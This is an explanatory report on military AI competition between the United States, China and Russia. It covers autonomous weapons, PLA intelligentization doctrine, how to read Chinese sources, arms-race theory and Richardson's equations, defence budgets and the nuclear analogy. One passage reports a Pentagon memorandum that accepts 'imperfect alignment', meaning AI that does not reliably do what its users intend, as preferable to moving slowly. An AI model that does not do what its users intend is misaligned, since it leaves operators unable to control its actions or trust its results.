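# Military AI competition between the major powers and China's thinking on restraint

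## Military AI, the powers that compete in it, and who speaks for China

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising targets, steering drones, planning operations, sorting intelligence, running supply lines and breaking into computer networks. The United States, China and Russia are all building it into their forces, and officials and journalists often call the competition a new arms race. Chinese officials publicly call for limits on some AI weapons while China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), continue to acquire AI. Judging how seriously to take those calls requires knowing roughly what the technology does, what the PLA plans to do with it, and which of the many Chinese people who discuss it speak for the decision-makers.

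### What military AI covers

Most military AI does not fire weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) lists uses including intelligence analysis, targeting advice, command and control, and routine office work. Arguments about restraint mostly concern a narrower set of tools.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy drone is a clear and fairly old example. Troops launch it from the ground, it patrols an area by itself, and when it detects a radar that fits criteria its makers set beforehand, it flies into the radar and destroys it. This doesn't require advanced AI, because the drone can detect the signal a working radar emits. Machine learning matters for targets that emit no such signal, such as a truck parked under trees.

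A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions to a commander, who still decides. In Gaza the Israeli army has used one called the Gospel, which proposes buildings to strike. Officers choose the weapon and decide how much civilian harm to accept. In principle this gives people far more control than they have over the Harpy, but in practice their control depends on how long an officer spends on each recommendation before approving it.

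The aircraft in a drone swarm coordinate with one another, so nobody has to pilot each one. A military would use a swarm to overwhelm the defences of an expensive target such as an aircraft carrier. According to a Hoover Institution paper on Chinese military AI, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew swarms of 67, then 119, then 200 fixed-wing drones, the last in May 2018. These numbers are a poor guide to capability. Ehang, a Chinese drone company, set a world record by flying 1,374 drones, but someone watching from the ground cannot tell how much any of these aircraft decide for themselves.

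Cyber tools find weaknesses in other people's software. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems, with no human help, hunted for flaws in one another's programs, exploited them and patched their own. A system called Mayhem won. Finding flaws is useful for both attack and defence, which makes cyber tools hard to fit into any agreement about weapons.

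Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on where autonomy begins. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 the treaty's members gave a group of experts two years to draft an international instrument, without deciding whether it should be binding. Most states want binding rules, but *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported that countries that already have the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant.

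### The Party's army and its three phases

The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, which founded it in 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic. Mao Zedong's rule that the Party commands the gun still holds. Orders come from the Party's Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the Party's general secretary. A state commission of the same name has the same members. Party committees and political commissars work alongside commanders inside the units. The Ministry of National Defence deals with foreign militaries and the press but commands no troops. A diplomat's promise about military AI therefore binds the PLA only if the Commission backs it.

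Xi also sets the PLA's goals at Party congresses. Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three phases, which *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes as successive but often overlapping. Mechanization provides tanks, aircraft and ships to what was once largely an army of foot soldiers. Informatization connects these machines through information technology so that commanders can see more, strike precisely, and fight in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization builds AI into weapons, command and decision-making.

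In October 2017, at the 19th Party Congress, Xi told the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020. He also told it to speed up intelligentization, so the PLA started on the third phase before it had finished the first. The next five-year plan required all three to advance together. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out two broader, longer-term goals: a fully modernized military by 2035 and a "world-class" one by 2050, which he takes to mean equal to the U.S. military.

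The nature of intelligentized war is much less settled than the dates. As of 2024 the PLA had published no official guidance on the concept, and Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate. The Chinese government was similarly vague in its 2002 defence white paper, where it wrote that war was developing towards informationization but gave little indication of what followed from that. According to Dahm, PLA writers then debated the idea, and the doctrine came out of that debate. He sees the same process under way with AI. One scholar at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology, quoted in the Hoover Institution paper, uses intelligentization broadly to cover people, equipment and ways of fighting.

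PLA theorists want first to paralyse an enemy's information networks and then to strike the isolated parts with long-range fire, and they expect AI to help most with the first step. In Dahm's comparison, American planners think more about using AI in lethal attacks. Chinese officers also see a chance to pass the United States while the technology is changing direction, which they call "overtaking on the curve".

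### The United States and Russia

PLA writers measure themselves mainly against the United States. In 2014 the Pentagon launched the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain its lead over China and Russia through learning systems, autonomous weapons and teams of humans and machines, and PLA academics followed it closely from the start. American spending on AI is hard to total because it is spread across the budgets of individual weapons. Dahm found $841 million of direct AI spending in the budget proposal for 2021, about 0.1 percent of the total. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon sought $54.6 billion for a single body, the Defence Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command on 30 September 2026, but it is not expected to exist for about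 another year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Russia has a much smaller AI industry but large ambitions. Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a government commission approved a plan to draw 30 percent of Russia's combat power from remote-controlled and AI-enabled machines by 2030. Russia's advantage is its experience in Ukraine, where both armies have used drones and AI on a large scale. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought, but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

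### How to weigh Chinese sources

Chinese authors have published thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles on AI and war. Very roughly, the more authoritative texts contain less about actual weapons.

Xi's speeches, the five-year plans and the defence white papers carry the most authority and settle the official line. After October 2017, for example, intelligentization was policy, and officers were left to discuss only what it meant. These sources are weak evidence of what the PLA has built. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that high-level plans are poor indicators of AI development in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as empty talk.

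Statements by the foreign and defence ministries come next. They show which position the government is prepared to defend before foreigners, and what they leave out is just as useful. On 13 November 2026 a reporter asked the defence ministry's spokesman, Chen Xi, about contacts with the American military, and mentioned word that the US defence secretary and the American commander in the Pacific might soon visit China. Chen described a working-group meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November and said that the two defence establishments were coordinating on dialogue "at different levels". He neither confirmed nor denied the visits. Readers who want to know whether China accepts some limit on military AI will often find answers like this.

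The Chinese and American accounts of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi differ, so it is safest to read both. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must stay under human control and said the two countries would continue their dialogue on AI. The American account, as described by War on the Rocks, announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* relies only on his statement, so until a Chinese text confirms the agreement, it is an American description of what Xi accepted.

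Officers debate one another in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper. Dahm judges that publication there implies the military establishment's tacit endorsement but falls well short of official guidance. He says PLA debates are robust and often contrarian, so a single alarming article may represent only one side. Who signed a text matters more than where it appeared. A commentary urging the PLA to use AI in command decisions came from the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which had power over the subject, whereas a lone officer's essay on robot swarms is closer to a proposal. Texts from the military academies need the same care, but academy staff teach future commanders and help write doctrine, so an idea that recurs in these texts deserves attention.

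Journal articles are the most candid source but the least authoritative. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of them, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12, and people with other or unknown affiliations wrote 11. Bresnick thinks it unlikely that they set out to mislead, since they were writing for one another. But civilian scholars may not know what the PLA has, and officers who know may lack permission to write about it. He does not claim that any of these writers influences policy.

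An article's language is a clue to its intended readers. Qi (2021) published *'Smart' warfare and China–U.S. stability* in English in a Peking University journal, which puts his argument before American specialists at least as much as Chinese ones. The Hoover Institution paper raises a similar suspicion that someone may have wanted foreigners to know about a secret Chinese programme for AI-enabled submarines, which came to light in English-language reporting.

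It is harder to tell how far retired officers speak for China. Some, like the former senior colonel Zhou Bo, now at Tsinghua University, write for Western newspapers and attend Track II talks, in which experts from two countries meet without formally representing their governments. They can explain how the PLA thinks, and sometimes float an idea that a serving officer could not. They no longer command anyone, but most are still Party members and so are not fully independent. Others have made careers as hawkish television commentators. Statements from either group are not evidence of an official decision.

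State tabloids, of which Global Times is the best known abroad, mix official text with commentary, and readers have to separate the two. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reprints the ministry's statement of 13 November under the ministry's byline, so it has the same authority as the original. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) combines a PLA Navy release with the views of Song Zhongping, whom the newspaper introduces as a military affairs expert. Only the release is official. The commentary indicates what tone the editors think suitable that week, which can be useful to know in a crisis.

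Translation distorts all of this, sometimes even when the government does the translating. In the official English of the 2019 defence white paper, intelligent warfare is "on the horizon", while Dahm's translation of the Chinese says there are signs that it is already emerging. The bilingual text of Chen's answer in Xinhua's *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调* (2026) has smaller differences. The English refers to "building" a stable relationship between the two militaries, but the Chinese verb, *baochi*, means keeping one. The English also uses the American ministry's new name, Department of War, where the Chinese still has Department of Defence.

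Individual words can also be hard to translate. Translators render *zhinenghua* as "intelligentized", "intelligent" or "smart". The word for autonomous, *zizhu*, also means independent, and in Chinese industrial policy it often refers to technology that China makes without foreign help. These labels alone are weak evidence of what a weapon can do. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, notes that weapons which Chinese sources advertise as autonomous or intelligentized have built on earlier work on unmanned systems and missiles, and that their real sophistication is hard to evaluate.

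Bresnick acknowledges that censorship affects the record because authors leave things out and the state can remove whole publications. Because criticising the PLA can damage a career, he treats a recommendation that China develop some technology as a sign that the author thinks China lacks it. That seems a fair way to read cautious people, and it makes an admission of weakness stronger evidence than a boast. But an engineer who writes that China is behind may also be asking for money.

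### A short chronology

- **July 2017:** China's government issues its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- **October 2017:** Xi tells the 19th Party Congress to speed up military intelligentization.
- **July 2019:** The Chinese government writes in a defence white paper that intelligentized warfare is emerging.
- **February 2022:** Russia invades Ukraine, and both sides come to rely heavily on drones.
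- **November 2024:** China and the United States agree that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to hold a dialogue on AI; Washington also announces a channel for AI incidents.
- **30 September 2026:** Hegseth announces plans for an American Autonomous Warfare Command.
- **19 November 2026:** Xi, Trump and Putin meet in Shenzhen and pledge a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a date.
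- **21 November 2026:** Governments in Geneva give themselves two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons.

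## What an arms race is, and whether military AI is one

Scholars of international relations define an arms race as two or more rival states building up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. Officials and journalists use the term more loosely, for almost any rivalry over weapons. Britain and Germany were in an arms race in the scholarly sense before the First World War. Germany began to build a battle fleet in 1898, and Britain built more ships in reply. In 1906 the Royal Navy launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship superior to any other afloat, and from then on each government ordered ships according to how many the other was building.

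In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace, who was studying whether serious disputes between states are more likely to end in war during an arms race, defined an arms race as abnormal growth in the military spending of at least two countries at the same time. The growth had to come from the rivalry rather than from domestic causes, the countries' foreign and defence policies had to depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities had to be roughly comparable. Wallace took real growth of 4 to 5 percent a year as normal, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. A budget doubles in about seven years at 10 percent growth, compared with about sixteen at 4.5 percent. Other scholars have set different thresholds or none, but most agree that the build-up has to be unusually fast.

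Much of what armed forces do with new technology falls outside this definition. Wallace did not count modernization, such as replacing forty-year-old tanks with better ones, as an arms race if spending grew at a normal pace, even when a particular rival was the reason for it. Governments can also compete to be first with a technology without building up weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in trying to reach the Moon. Commercial competition in AI is even further from an arms race. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and China's DeepSeek for customers and engineers, and would do so even if no army bought its products.

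Commercial competition can still shift military power between countries over decades. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, gives the industrial revolution as an example. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactures and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe produced 62 percent and China 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. A government can therefore have strategic reasons to want its AI companies to win, even if no country is racing to build weapons.

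### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why two governments that do not want a war would race anyway. John Herz, a German-American political scientist, introduced the term in 1950. In its standard form, which Robert Jervis gave in 1978, much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Suppose one country buys missile interceptors because it fears an attack. Its neighbour's missiles now deter less, so the neighbour buys more. The first country sees the larger missile force and concludes that it was right to be afraid. This can go on even if both want only safety, because neither can see the other's intentions and much of the equipment would work equally well in an attack.

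Charles Glaser, another political scientist, pointed out in 1997 that Jervis's definition doesn't explain why making a neighbour less secure is harmful, since a less secure neighbour may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the neighbour's response, which can leave both countries poorer and no safer, or make war worse for everyone. Scharre gives the example of poison gas, which Germany developed in the First World War partly because it feared French progress with chemical weapons. Both armies suffered from gas and gained little. Glaser also thinks that arming is sometimes sensible even when the rival will respond, such as when a new technology threatens to wipe out a country's existing advantage. An American admiral who worries that cheap drones could sink his carriers might reasonably think he is in that position.

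With AI the dilemma may concern speed more than numbers. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its competitors let "Terminators" make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre fears that each state would automate more to keep up, until commanders could no longer follow the fighting or stop it. He compares this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predator and prey both get faster over many generations and neither gains on the other. This competition in speed doesn't meet the strict definition of an arms race, because no state has to increase its military budget.

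The New York Times reviewed more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, which relayed the newspaper's report in November 2026. Some of the researchers fear that AI would help American forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles in a crisis. Chinese military institutes are meanwhile studying whether AI could help protect the country's nuclear forces. This looks like the first two steps of a security dilemma, although the studies are evidence of what researchers worry about, not of what the Central Military Commission has decided to buy.

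### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was an English physicist who worked out how to forecast the weather by calculation. He was also a Quaker who had driven ambulances in France during the First World War, and in the 1930s he tried to describe arms races with the same kind of mathematics. His model has two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armaments of two states, usually measured by what they spend, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those armaments grow or shrink. The term ky is the reaction: the more the rival has, the faster the first state arms, and k measures how strongly it responds. The term −ax is fatigue, the cost of the weapons the state already has, which slows its arming. The constant g is grievance, meaning ambition or resentment that would push the state to arm even if the rival had nothing. The constants l, b and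 h are the second state's equivalents of k, a and g.

The two states settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, which means that fatigue outweighs reaction. If kl is greater, armaments grow without limit. Suppose a = b = 0.2 and g = h = 10, time is measured in years, and both states start with no weapons. If they ignored each other, k and l would be zero and each would stop at 50. With a mild reaction of k = l = 0.1, ab is 0.04 and kl is 0.01, so both settle at 100. Half of each arsenal then exists only because the two states react to each other, and neither is ahead. With a stronger reaction of k = l = 0.3, kl is 0.09 and both arsenals grow without limit.

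| Year | Armaments of each state, k = l = 0.1 | Armaments of each state, k = l = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 63 | 172 |
| 20 | 86 | 639 |
| 30 | 95 | 1,909 |

In the runaway case, growth approaches 10 percent a year, which is also Wallace's threshold. But the mild pair also grows by more than 10 percent a year for roughly the first seven years, because it starts from nothing. Military AI is starting from nearly nothing too, so a few years of very fast growth would be consistent with either case.

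One state alone can stop the race by reacting less strongly. If the first state keeps its reaction of 0.3 and the second reacts with only 0.1, kl falls to 0.03, below 0.04, and the two settle at 500 and 300. The second state has prevented a runaway race, but its rival has two-thirds more weapons.

Richardson left out a great deal, and he described his equations as showing what people would do if they did not stop to think. His states cannot plan ahead, bargain or bluff, abilities that game theorists later added. They also never run out of money, as real governments do. Each state responds to the arms its rival actually has, whereas governments respond to estimates. In the late 1950s, American politicians demanded more missiles to close a gap with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Finally, x is a single quantity. Analysts could count battleships, but a better target-recognition program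 might double the value of a thousand drones without changing their number.

### Scharre's case against the phrase

Scharre published his essay in 2021, after several American officials had begun to talk about an AI arms race. He goes through Wallace's definition of an arms race.

He first argues that the word "arms" doesn't fit, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. Countries that adopt it across their economies are, in his view, in a technology race at most. He then grants that the rivals meet Wallace's conditions, since he thinks the United States and China are certainly competing and arguably have comparable capabilities and defence policies that depend on each other.

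Scharre argues that military AI spending is too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies invested much more, but mostly in things other than weapons, so including their money would raise the total but weaken the claim that the race is about arms.

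This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows and 0.7 percent is a level. An item that small could be doubling every year. Scharre could answer that Wallace meant total military spending, and that doubling $5 billion would add less than one percent to the American total. That is a fair reading of Wallace, but it oddly implies that no competition in a cheap technology could ever be an arms race, however frantic. Whether military AI counts as an arms race therefore depends partly on whether one measures AI spending or total military spending, and the 2026 figures for both are much larger.

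### The budgets

For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of this, about 7 percent, under next-generation technology and autonomy. That is twenty times the amount and ten times the share in Scharre's figures, but the comparison overstates the growth because the 2020 estimate covered research and development, while the new heading includes much else. It includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure, chiefly government-owned computing, and $53.6 billion for drones, of which $14.4 billion is for shooting down hostile drones and $13.5 billion is for supply lines.

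The most quoted number, the rise in the Defence Autonomous Warfare Group's budget from $226 million to more than $50 billion, is a worse guide. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request gathers all unmanned efforts under one body for the first time, which means much of the increase is a change in accounting. A fairer comparison, from ExecutiveGov, is that spending on drones and counter-drone systems would pass $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. That increase is still many times Wallace's threshold. Ars Technica calculated in *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026) that the request for the Group alone would rank among the world's ten largest military budgets.

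So far this is only a request. The administration put all $102.5 billion into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. House appropriators called that approach "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. By November 2026 Congress had not advanced the package, UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported, and it had until 11 December to settle the budget. The Senate's own bill includes an extra $3 billion for the Group, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. In October Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion, which he called a one-time investment. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if Congress refuses, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep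 buying cheap drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. A one-time increase or a switch from jets to drones would not be the spiral that Wallace had in mind.

The total budget depends on the same vote. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the request 42 percent above the current year's budget, which implies a current budget of a little over $1 trillion. Defense Daily reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, expects the final figure to be closer to $1 trillion, which would mean hardly any growth. The Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee calls its proposal the largest discretionary defence budget in American history after inflation. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill,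 2027* puts the proposal at only 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

China publishes its total defence budget but not the share spent on AI. The announced budget rose by more than 10 percent in almost every year from 1989 to 2015 and has risen by single-digit percentages since, including 7.2 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. Foreign analysts generally think that China spends more than it announces. Taken at face value, these numbers put China above Wallace's normal range and below his threshold, and they show that its budget grew fastest before Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017. The only evidence on AI spending is hearsay. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, cites some researchers who say that China's spending is comparable to America's, but it adds that budgets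 are classified and that nobody can say exactly which country is ahead.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that the Trump administration's proposed spending on AI and drones is growing abnormally fast. Congress will decide whether to approve the money. Without a figure for Chinese spending, outsiders can't check whether the two countries meet Wallace's requirement that both sides' spending surge at the same time.

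### American policy and the AI companies

American officials no longer share Scharre's caution about the phrase. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said there might be an AI arms race but the United States was not yet in it. In July 2025 the White House opened its *AI Action Plan* by declaring the country in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Breaking Defense noted from other passages that the rival is mainly China. Most of the plan concerns the economy, and it invokes the space race, which was a contest in technology by the definition above. The military section calls on the United States to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" and proposes a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems at the Pentagon, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

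Hegseth went further in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He ordered an "AI-first" force and started seven projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies work out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The newest commercial models are to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and a board that meets monthly can waive any internal rule that causes delay, unless a law requires the rule. Hegseth himself used the phrase "the AI arms race". He named no rival state in the public text and described the race as "fueled by" commercial innovation in America's private sector.

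That explanation matters because Wallace's definition of an arms race excludes build-ups with domestic causes. If the Pentagon is hurrying because American companies release a better model every few months, it would hurry to some extent even without China. The two motives are difficult to separate, since Hegseth also wrote of staying ahead of adversaries, and the memorandum has classified annexes that may be more specific.

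On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to run their models on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* says that 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used its general AI platform within five months. DW reported that Anthropic was not among the eight because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use. The agreements weaken Scharre's argument for setting private investment aside, which was that most of it did not go into weapons. Most of it still doesn't, but models that companies built for civilian customers now go directly onto networks that the military uses to plan operations. To judge what it faces, China's military therefore has to watch OpenAI's releases as well as the Pentagon's budget.

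*Drawing the Line* (2026), from a centre at China's Fudan University, analysed the agreements within six weeks, but publishing an analysis is very different from building a weapon. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank in Beijing, told a meeting in Penang in September 2026 that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He doesn't speak for the government. As an answer, he proposed open-source AI, which other countries could use to avoid depending on American companies. That is more a matter of technological rivalry than of arms.

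Scharre had warned in 2021 that talk of a race could do damage, because people who believe they are racing cut corners on testing. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 an Osprey encountered that condition and crashed, killing 19 people. Hegseth gives the kind of instruction Scharre was worried about in his memorandum. He tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. Two countries can create this danger for each other without increasing their spending, whether or not Wallace would have called the competition an arms race.

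### Two chains of reaction

In an arms race, each side arms because of the other, so spending alone does not make one. Two episodes between the United States and China are the most plausible examples.

The earlier one starts with the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy of 2014, which PLA academics followed closely. In March 2016 Chen Hanghui, of the PLA's Nanjing Army Command College, wrote on the military's website that AI would change the rules of war. China's national AI plan and Xi's order to speed up intelligentization followed in 2017. The Pentagon's first AI strategy, in 2018, in turn cited Chinese and Russian investment, and by 2020 the US Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, was writing about a "digital arms race with China".

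The American documents came first, and Chinese officers certainly read them, but it is an inference that the Party leadership acted because of them. AlphaGo was another possible cause. This program from Google's laboratory DeepMind finished beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go three days before Chen's article appeared on 18 March 2016. China also had an AI industry that its government wanted to support, and the 2017 plan is largely about the economy. The American strategy most likely influenced how the PLA thought about AI and helped officers who already wanted military AI. China would almost certainly have built it without the Third Offset, although perhaps later or with different priorities. The chain of reactions also began before 2014, since the Third Offset was itself a response to Chinese and Russian gains in missiles and other precision weapons.

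The second chain began at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, where the PLA showed several types of drone that could fly into battle beside fighter jets. Three US defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that Pentagon officials had concluded the American programme for such aircraft was behind and had pressed American companies to move faster. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian weapons company, started producing similar drones at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said this was part of an effort to close the gap.

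This is the stronger of the two cases because officials themselves say they were reacting. But the officials are unnamed, they work for a department that was about to ask for record sums, and only one of them connects the early start to China. The programme is also older than the parade. The Air Force had picked Anduril in April 2024 as one of two companies to build prototypes, and Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. Anduril also had a good reason to start early because it was competing for production orders. At most, the parade explains why the start came three months early. In Richardson's terms, this is evidence that k is greater than zero, but it gives very little idea of how large k is.

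The American Replicator programme shows how far a reaction can fall short of its aim. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers by fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. No other American decision on military AI is so clearly linked to China. Replicator then struggled to meet its targets, and in late 2025 the Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command, where it became the Defence Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DroneXL (2026).

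### Russia and the war in Ukraine

Russia is the only one of the three powers that is testing these weapons in a large war of its own. Its best-known one is the Lancet, a small drone that circles over the battlefield and then dives into a target. US officials told Frenkel and colleagues that Russia is building Lancets that pick targets autonomously, and that it was thought to be ahead of the United States in factories for advanced drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described another Russian attack drone, the V2U, which searches for targets by itself. It reported that the drone's computer was Chinese and built around a chip from the American company Nvidia. Both claims come from Russia's opponents, but they are plausible because the fighting gives Russia a strong reason to want such drones.

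Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, and both armies have learned to jam it. One remedy is software that keeps the drone on its target for the last stretch of the flight after the signal is lost. Another, which needs no AI, is a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone and cannot be jammed. Engineers on each side try to counter the other's latest technique, and the other side then tries to counter theirs, often within months. This is the closest thing in military AI to an arms race in the biologists' sense. It took a war to produce it, and Wallace's peacetime growth rates are not much help in describing it.

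The United States has mainly learned from Ukraine that quantity matters. In December 2025 the Pentagon began a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or less than $3,000 each, ExecutiveGov reported. Hegseth wants hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the military has been slow to bring the lessons of modern battlefields into its training and doctrine. China has to learn secondhand, because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. But Chinese manufacturers supply parts for drones on both sides of the front, and presumably learn something from what their customers ask for.

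Russia doesn't fit well into an arms race with the United States and China. Its military spending has risen sharply since 2022, but because of the war, and its AI industry doesn't match theirs. If an arms race requires comparable capabilities, as Wallace holds, only the United States and China qualify. But the competition extends well beyond them. Frenkel and colleagues list India, Israel and Iran among the countries investing in military AI, with Turkey and Pakistan gaining access as the technology spreads. France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming partly in reaction to an ally, because they doubt America's commitment to NATO.

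Adding a state can remove the equilibrium in Richardson's model. In the mild case, two states with reactions of 0.1 settle at 100 each. If a third, identical state joins them, each reacts to two rivals, the combined reaction equals the fatigue of 0.2, and the equilibrium disappears. All three then arm by another 10 units every year, indefinitely, although none of them has become more aggressive. Finding out whether the real powers are near that point would require spending figures that all three governments keep largely secret.

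## Where the comparison with the nuclear arms race holds and where it fails

Officials who call military AI a new arms race are usually comparing it to the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some policy proposals draw on the comparison. In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for an AI regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. That October Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated nuclear treaties with Moscow in the 1970s, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison urged governments to use the lessons of nuclear arms control to head off an AI arms race. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think this is a mistake, as they explain in *Crossing the Trap of the Nuclear Analogy* (2025). Both sides agree that the technologies differ, but they disagree about how much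 the differences matter. Some of the differences make racing less likely.

### Counting, effects and sufficiency

Nuclear forces consist largely of big objects. Photographs from Corona satellites gave the United States an exact count of Soviet ballistic missiles, according to the journal *National Reconnaissance*. When photographs were not enough, inspectors could measure radiation. They used the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish the Soviet SS-20 missile, which a 1987 treaty banned, from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

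Military software is much harder to count than nuclear weapons. Two drones that look identical may run very different programs, and an update can change both overnight. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *The Impact of America's AI Armaments on China–US Strategic Stability*, point out that military software can sit in ordinary data centres, and that inspectors who got inside might still not understand what they found. This makes racing more likely, because a government that can't count its rival's weapons tends to plan for the worst. The difference from nuclear weapons is one of degree, though, because the chips that train large models can in principle be counted. Cai Cuihong (2025), in *Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?*, cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States has about 74 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14 percent.

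The effects of nuclear weapons were plain after Hiroshima. Fear of them restrained leaders, and Su and Jia say the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed governments towards controls. AI had produced no such crisis when they wrote. An army may not learn how good its targeting software is until it fights, and an enemy will know even less. This uncertainty can exaggerate fears and probably makes an arms race more likely, although it also gives sceptical generals a reason not to buy the software.

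The most important difference is probably sufficiency. A nuclear power has a secure second strike if enough of its warheads would survive any attack to destroy the attacker in return. Beyond that point, more warheads add little. In the 1960s, analysts working for Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy barely more. The superpowers still built tens of thousands, partly because each aimed many of its warheads at the other's missiles. Sufficiency never ended the race by itself, but it gave governments a defensible place to stop, and China kept a small arsenal for decades on roughly this reasoning.

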